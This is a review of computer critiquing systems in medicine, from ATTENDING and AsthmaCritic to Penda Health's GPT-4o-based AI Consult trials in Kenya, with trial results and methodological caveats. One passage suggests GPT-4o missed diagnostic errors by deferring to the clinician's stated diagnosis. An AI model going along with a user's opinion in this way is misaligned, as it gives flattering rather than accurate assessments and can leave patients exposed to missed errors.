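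Much of the effect was on preventive care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, which the residents presumably already knew about. Randolph Miller (2005) similarly argues that clinicians in general have too many tasks to always do what they know to be good practice, and that reminders help with such lapses. ATTENDING dealt with gaps in knowledge, which call for an explanation rather than a reminder. For example, an anesthetist might remember that the patient has asthma but not know that thiopental can tighten the airways.

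HELP, the information system of LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, monitored hospital infections and antibiotic use. Kuilboer names it as an early success because it commented at the time of care and used only data that the staff already recorded. *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents* (Evans and colleagues, 1998) describes a later program on the same system that recommended drugs and warned doctors about problems with their own choices. In the year after one intensive care unit adopted it, orders for drugs to which the patient had reported an allergy fell from about 13 to 6 per 100 patients, and cases in which the antibiotic did not suit the bacteria fell from 18 to 2 per 100. The hospital compared that year with the two years before it, so other changes in the unit may explain some of the improvement.

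### How a reminder differs from a critique

A rule that warns a doctor who orders penicillin for an allergic patient is a very small critiquing system, because it takes the doctor's decision as input and comments on its risk. But it checks for only one danger of one order, and does not consider what the order is for or whether the rest of the plan makes sense. Many reminders do not need a decision at all. For example, a reminder about an overdue vaccination depends only on the patient's record and appears whatever the doctor is planning.

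ASTI, a French program that checks prescriptions against national guidelines, shows what it takes to get from a rule to a critique. Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues (2010), in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, explain that earlier versions worked out the recommended drugs and raised an alert if the doctor's choice was not among them. This detected bad prescriptions efficiently, but it could not explain what was wrong with them. A guideline might recommend metformin as the first treatment for type 2 diabetes and an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor (AGI) as the second. Three different mistakes are then possible:

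| Doctor prescribes | Patient needs a first treatment | Patient needs a second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin | No comment | No comment |
| AGI | AGI is a second-line drug; start with metformin | No comment |
| Another drug | Not recommended; start with metformin | Not recommended; use metformin first, then AGI |

In the middle column, both mistakes have the same remedy, so the early versions would have displayed the same message for each. But the doctor who prescribed AGI had the right drugs in the wrong order, while the other doctor chose a drug outside the guideline. The newer version generated a separate rule and explanation for each mistake. It also needed some general medical knowledge that guidelines leave out, such as the fact that a doctor can lower the dose of a drug the patient tolerates badly.

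Lamy and her or his colleagues checked the program on more than 2,000 test cases and were planning a randomized trial.

ASTI prompted the doctor for information that records usually lacked, such as how well an earlier drug had worked, and stored the answers for later visits.

### From a plan at Yale to a trial in Delft

According to the abstract on Grantome, Perry Miller's group planned an experiment with HT-ATTENDING, followed by a period of clinical use in which the group would try out changes to the program. The experiment does not seem to have led to a published result, so it is unclear whether it took place.

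*Computed Critiquing Integrated into Daily Clinical Practice Affects Physicians' Behavior* (Kuilboer, van Wijk and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial of AsthmaCritic, a Dutch critiquing system, in 32 general practices with 40 doctors. The researchers randomly gave the program to half of the practices and left the others to work as usual. They followed both groups for five months after a five-month baseline period. All of the doctors had access to the national guidelines on which the program was based.

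AsthmaCritic ran automatically whenever the electronic record contained a diagnosis or prescription related to asthma or COPD. The doctor could wait for the comments, interrupt the analysis and let it finish in the background, or ignore the result.

The group chose outcomes that the guidelines had recently changed:

| Outcome | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Contacts with patients | Rose significantly at ages 12–39 |
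| Peak flow measurements (how fast a patient can breathe out) | Rose significantly at ages 0–11 and 12–39 |
| FEV1 measurements (how much air a patient breathes out in one second) | Rose significantly at ages 0–11 |
| Cromoglycate, an older asthma drug | Prescriptions fell significantly at ages 12–39 |
| Three other drugs that the guidelines discouraged | No significant change |

The effect on measurement was larger than the effect on prescribing. Kuilboer reports that peak flow measurements rose by up to half or more, though from a low base of fewer than one per ten patients in five months. A doctor can measure peak flow in the office with a simple device, whereas an FEV1 test required a referral. Prescriptions for the other three drugs could not fall much because doctors already rarely prescribed them.

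These results are weaker than they appear. The trial made about 28 comparisons, across seven outcomes and four age groups. Five were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. The count of measurements also came from the same records that the program read, and doctors in the AsthmaCritic group had changed how they kept those records, entering more of their measurements in coded form. Some of them may have started recording measurements that they would previously have taken without writing down. The trial did not measure whether patients had fewer attacks or breathed more easily.

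According to its usage log, AsthmaCritic completed 10,863 analyses, about five per doctor per working day, and 97 percent of them produced comments. Doctors opened only 32 percent of this feedback and spent a median of nine seconds on it. An analysis took about half a minute, and doctors waited for it to finish only 22 percent of the time.

### Advice on request and advice without asking

Critiquing systems that run automatically reach doctors who would never think to ask for advice. The toolkit that Randolph Miller and Masarie proposed was weak in this respect because it relied on doctors to ask. Lamy and colleagues cite two reviews, which found that decision support improved medical practice in 64 and 68 percent of trials. The first, *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes* (2005), by Garg and colleagues, also suggests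 that automatic prompting matters. It found an improvement in 73 percent of trials of programs that prompted the user automatically, compared with 47 percent for programs that the user had to start.

Comparing automatic and on-demand programs across separate trials can mislead, because the automatic programs may have dealt with easier problems. In *Electronic Alerts Versus On-Demand Decision Support to Improve Dyslipidemia Treatment* (2008), van Wyk and colleagues compared the two directly in 38 Dutch general practices, using the same guideline on cholesterol and other blood fats for both. After a year, doctors who received alerts had screened 65 percent of the patients who needed it, compared with 35 percent for doctors who had to ask for the advice and 25 percent for doctors without the program.

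This is strong evidence for unsolicited advice but not for critiquing, because an oracle can also give its answer without being asked, by reading the record and displaying a diagnosis as soon as it has enough findings. Lamy and colleagues write that critiquing systems have a greater effect than on-demand ones, but the two kinds of system differ in both what the program comments on and who starts the exchange.

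In the second review, *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005), Kawamoto and colleagues found that programs did better when they recommended an action than when they only assessed the patient. This result favors something like an oracle. A critic that tells the doctor what to do instead, as ATTENDING arguably did with ketamine, would also count as making a recommendation, but one that only points out a problem might not.

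The kind of decision also matters. In a 1998 review of 68 trials by Hunt and colleagues, programs that advised on treatment or prevention improved practice in 33 of 45 trials, while diagnostic programs did so in only one of five. Diagnostic programs may have done worse because most followed the oracle model, which would support its critics, or because diagnosis is harder to improve. Five trials are too few to separate the two explanations.

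### Alerts that doctors override

Doctors learn to dismiss unsolicited advice. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Some overrides are correct, for example when an alert warns against combining two drugs that the patient has taken together safely for years. But a doctor who overrides most alerts for good reasons may still miss an important one.

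False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of checks grows. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, sees over 1,000 patients a day, and its language-model assistant makes more than 8,000 checks, or roughly eight per visit. Even if each check had only a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, about a third of visits would have at least one, which could make the program very annoying to use.

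*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's AI Consult, the best-documented critiquing system to use a language model in routine care.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They treat patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints, often without a specialist to ask. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders for some common conditions to its electronic record. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40 percent, the national baseline, to over 90 percent within a year, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The rules covered too few situations to help with most diagnoses.

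In February 2024, Penda introduced a first version of AI Consult, which gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda's staff reviewed 100 of its responses, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and found none harmful. However, clinicians often did not act on correct advice.

The second version, from January 2025, runs without a request. When the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record and moves on, the program sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a color, a reason for it, and an action to consider:

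- **Green** means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a check mark.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open it.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can leave the plan as it is.

In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. AI Consult is a critic in the sense used since 1983, because the clinician writes the diagnosis and treatment first. It also comments earlier than ATTENDING did. After the first notes, it can point out a missing vital sign or a question the clinician has not asked.

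Penda worked out when to check the clinician's plan by trial and error. It first considered doing so when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. An early design showed only red alerts, and clinicians waited after every entry in case one was coming, so Penda added the green check mark. It also relaxed its standard for patient histories, because alerts about every missing detail would have forced clinicians to change their practice too much. Other changes stopped the program from recommending tests the clinics did not have and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

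### Fewer errors, with some persuasion

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. The study ran from January to April 2025 and covered almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the program. The table shows the results for March and April. Its error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

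| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18) |

The panel judged that clinicians with the program still made a treatment error in half of their visits. These judgments were somewhat uncertain, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether there was an error with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, only slightly better than van der Lei's reviewers. The physicians also judged records rather than patients, so a program that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes will make their care look better even where the care is the same.

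In the first month, clinicians with the program made 17 percent fewer errors in history-taking and 14 percent fewer in choosing tests. They made only 6 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 4 percent fewer treatment errors, and both differences could have been due to chance. Penda could see why these effects were small, because it also ran AI Consult for the other clinicians with the alerts hidden. In both groups, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, so the clinicians who could see the alerts were mostly not acting on them.

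Penda then appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to promote the program, coached individual clinicians, and told each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 percent in the group with the program and stayed at 40 percent in the other group. The later results therefore reflect both the program and the campaign to promote it. The least responsive tenth of clinicians got worse again toward the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians were disengaged.

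The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. Among those with the program, the share of visits in which the first check of some part of the record came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent, while it did not fall among those without it. Perry Miller had hoped for this kind of learning when he tried ATTENDING with residents.

A green check mark was not a reliable sign of good care:

| Last color shown, or that would have been shown | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
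|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colors ranked visits in the right order, but the physicians found a diagnostic error in about one in five visits that ended in green. Some of these errors must reflect disagreement among the physicians. Others may have arisen because GPT-4o read the clinician's diagnosis before judging it, and language models tend to go along with a doctor's opinion, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

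OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the investigators worked for Penda.

### Did the patients do better?

In the first study, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 percent of the patients did not answer the follow-up call.

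In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a larger test of patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI supplied computing credits to Penda but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The trial was not independent of Penda, because three of the investigators worked there and two of them held stock options in the company. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which patients had a treatment failure, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

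Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the program and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the program, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients with the program and 9 percent of those without it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, which is true of the adjusted odds but not of the raw failure rates.

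The trial was too small to settle whether the comments reduce failures. The investigators had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a large effect to expect from comments on a clinician's notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors would prevent few bad outcomes.

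Some other results were better. Among 2,000 records that the physicians reviewed, those from clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. The program cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups. But the program did not significantly change correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever, or how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. It is not clear why the ratings improved without a significant change in these decisions, though some of the patient groups were small.

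The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly 92%, neutral 4%, somewhat or clearly not 4% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 20%, partly 57%, not at all 23% |
| Was the clinician's response to it justified? | Yes 28%, no 72% |

Clinicians ignored about a quarter of the most serious alerts, a low rate compared with overrides of drug alerts, but they followed only a fifth completely. The physicians considered most of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues did not add incentives or enforcement, unlike the earlier campaign.

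Earlier use of the program is another reason to expect a small difference. The trial started in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the group without the program had probably used it that spring. If they had learned to avoid red alerts, they would have kept that habit during the trial.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. The case partly counters the worry that a critic only refines a plan the doctor should have dropped, because the alert sent her back to examine the patient. She finds the program's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

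### Programs that answer directly

Oracles are used much more widely than critics. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care every day. Most of them presumably have no plan to criticize, so they describe a problem and receive an answer. In the same month, according to AJMC's *OpenAI for Healthcare Aims to Streamline Clinical Workflows, Reduce Administrative Burden* (2026), OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, which gives health care organizations answers drawn from medical evidence and their own guidance. Whether a program acts as an oracle or a critic now often depends on what the user types, since a doctor can either describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or paste in a plan and ask for criticism.

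Answers given directly to patients have had a mixed reception. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that Mount Sinai researchers found OpenAI's consumer health tool underestimated the urgency of some serious emergencies and mental health crises. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Sumant Ranji advises patients not to use public language models for diagnosis or triage for now. He argues that clinicians are still better at reaching a diagnosis from unstructured and incomplete information. Blois made a similar point in 1980 about the start of a case. These judgments concern particular models, and newer ones may do better.

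A single clinic may also combine the designs. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that the AI could draft notes for the clinician to edit, which might leave time for more patients. The clinician would then critique the AI's draft.

None of these deployments compared a critic with an oracle. The Kenyan clinicians had either AI Consult or no AI Consult, and the Dutch doctors had either AsthmaCritic or their usual routine. Comparing results across the studies would not isolate the effect of the design, because the studies also differed in other ways, including the clinicians' training, the illnesses and the strength of the program. Penda's change from a button to automatic comments does not isolate it either, because the timing, the interface and the amount of coaching changed at the same time.

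A direct comparison would be feasible on a system like Penda's. The same model could show one group of clinicians its diagnosis and treatment as soon as they entered the history, and show another group only its comments on their decisions. Bad patient outcomes would again be too rare to compare, but errors are common enough. To detect a difference of three percentage points in diagnostic errors, physicians would have to rate roughly 3,700 visits per group, and somewhat more because each clinician treats many patients. Physicians rated 5,666 visits in Penda's first study.
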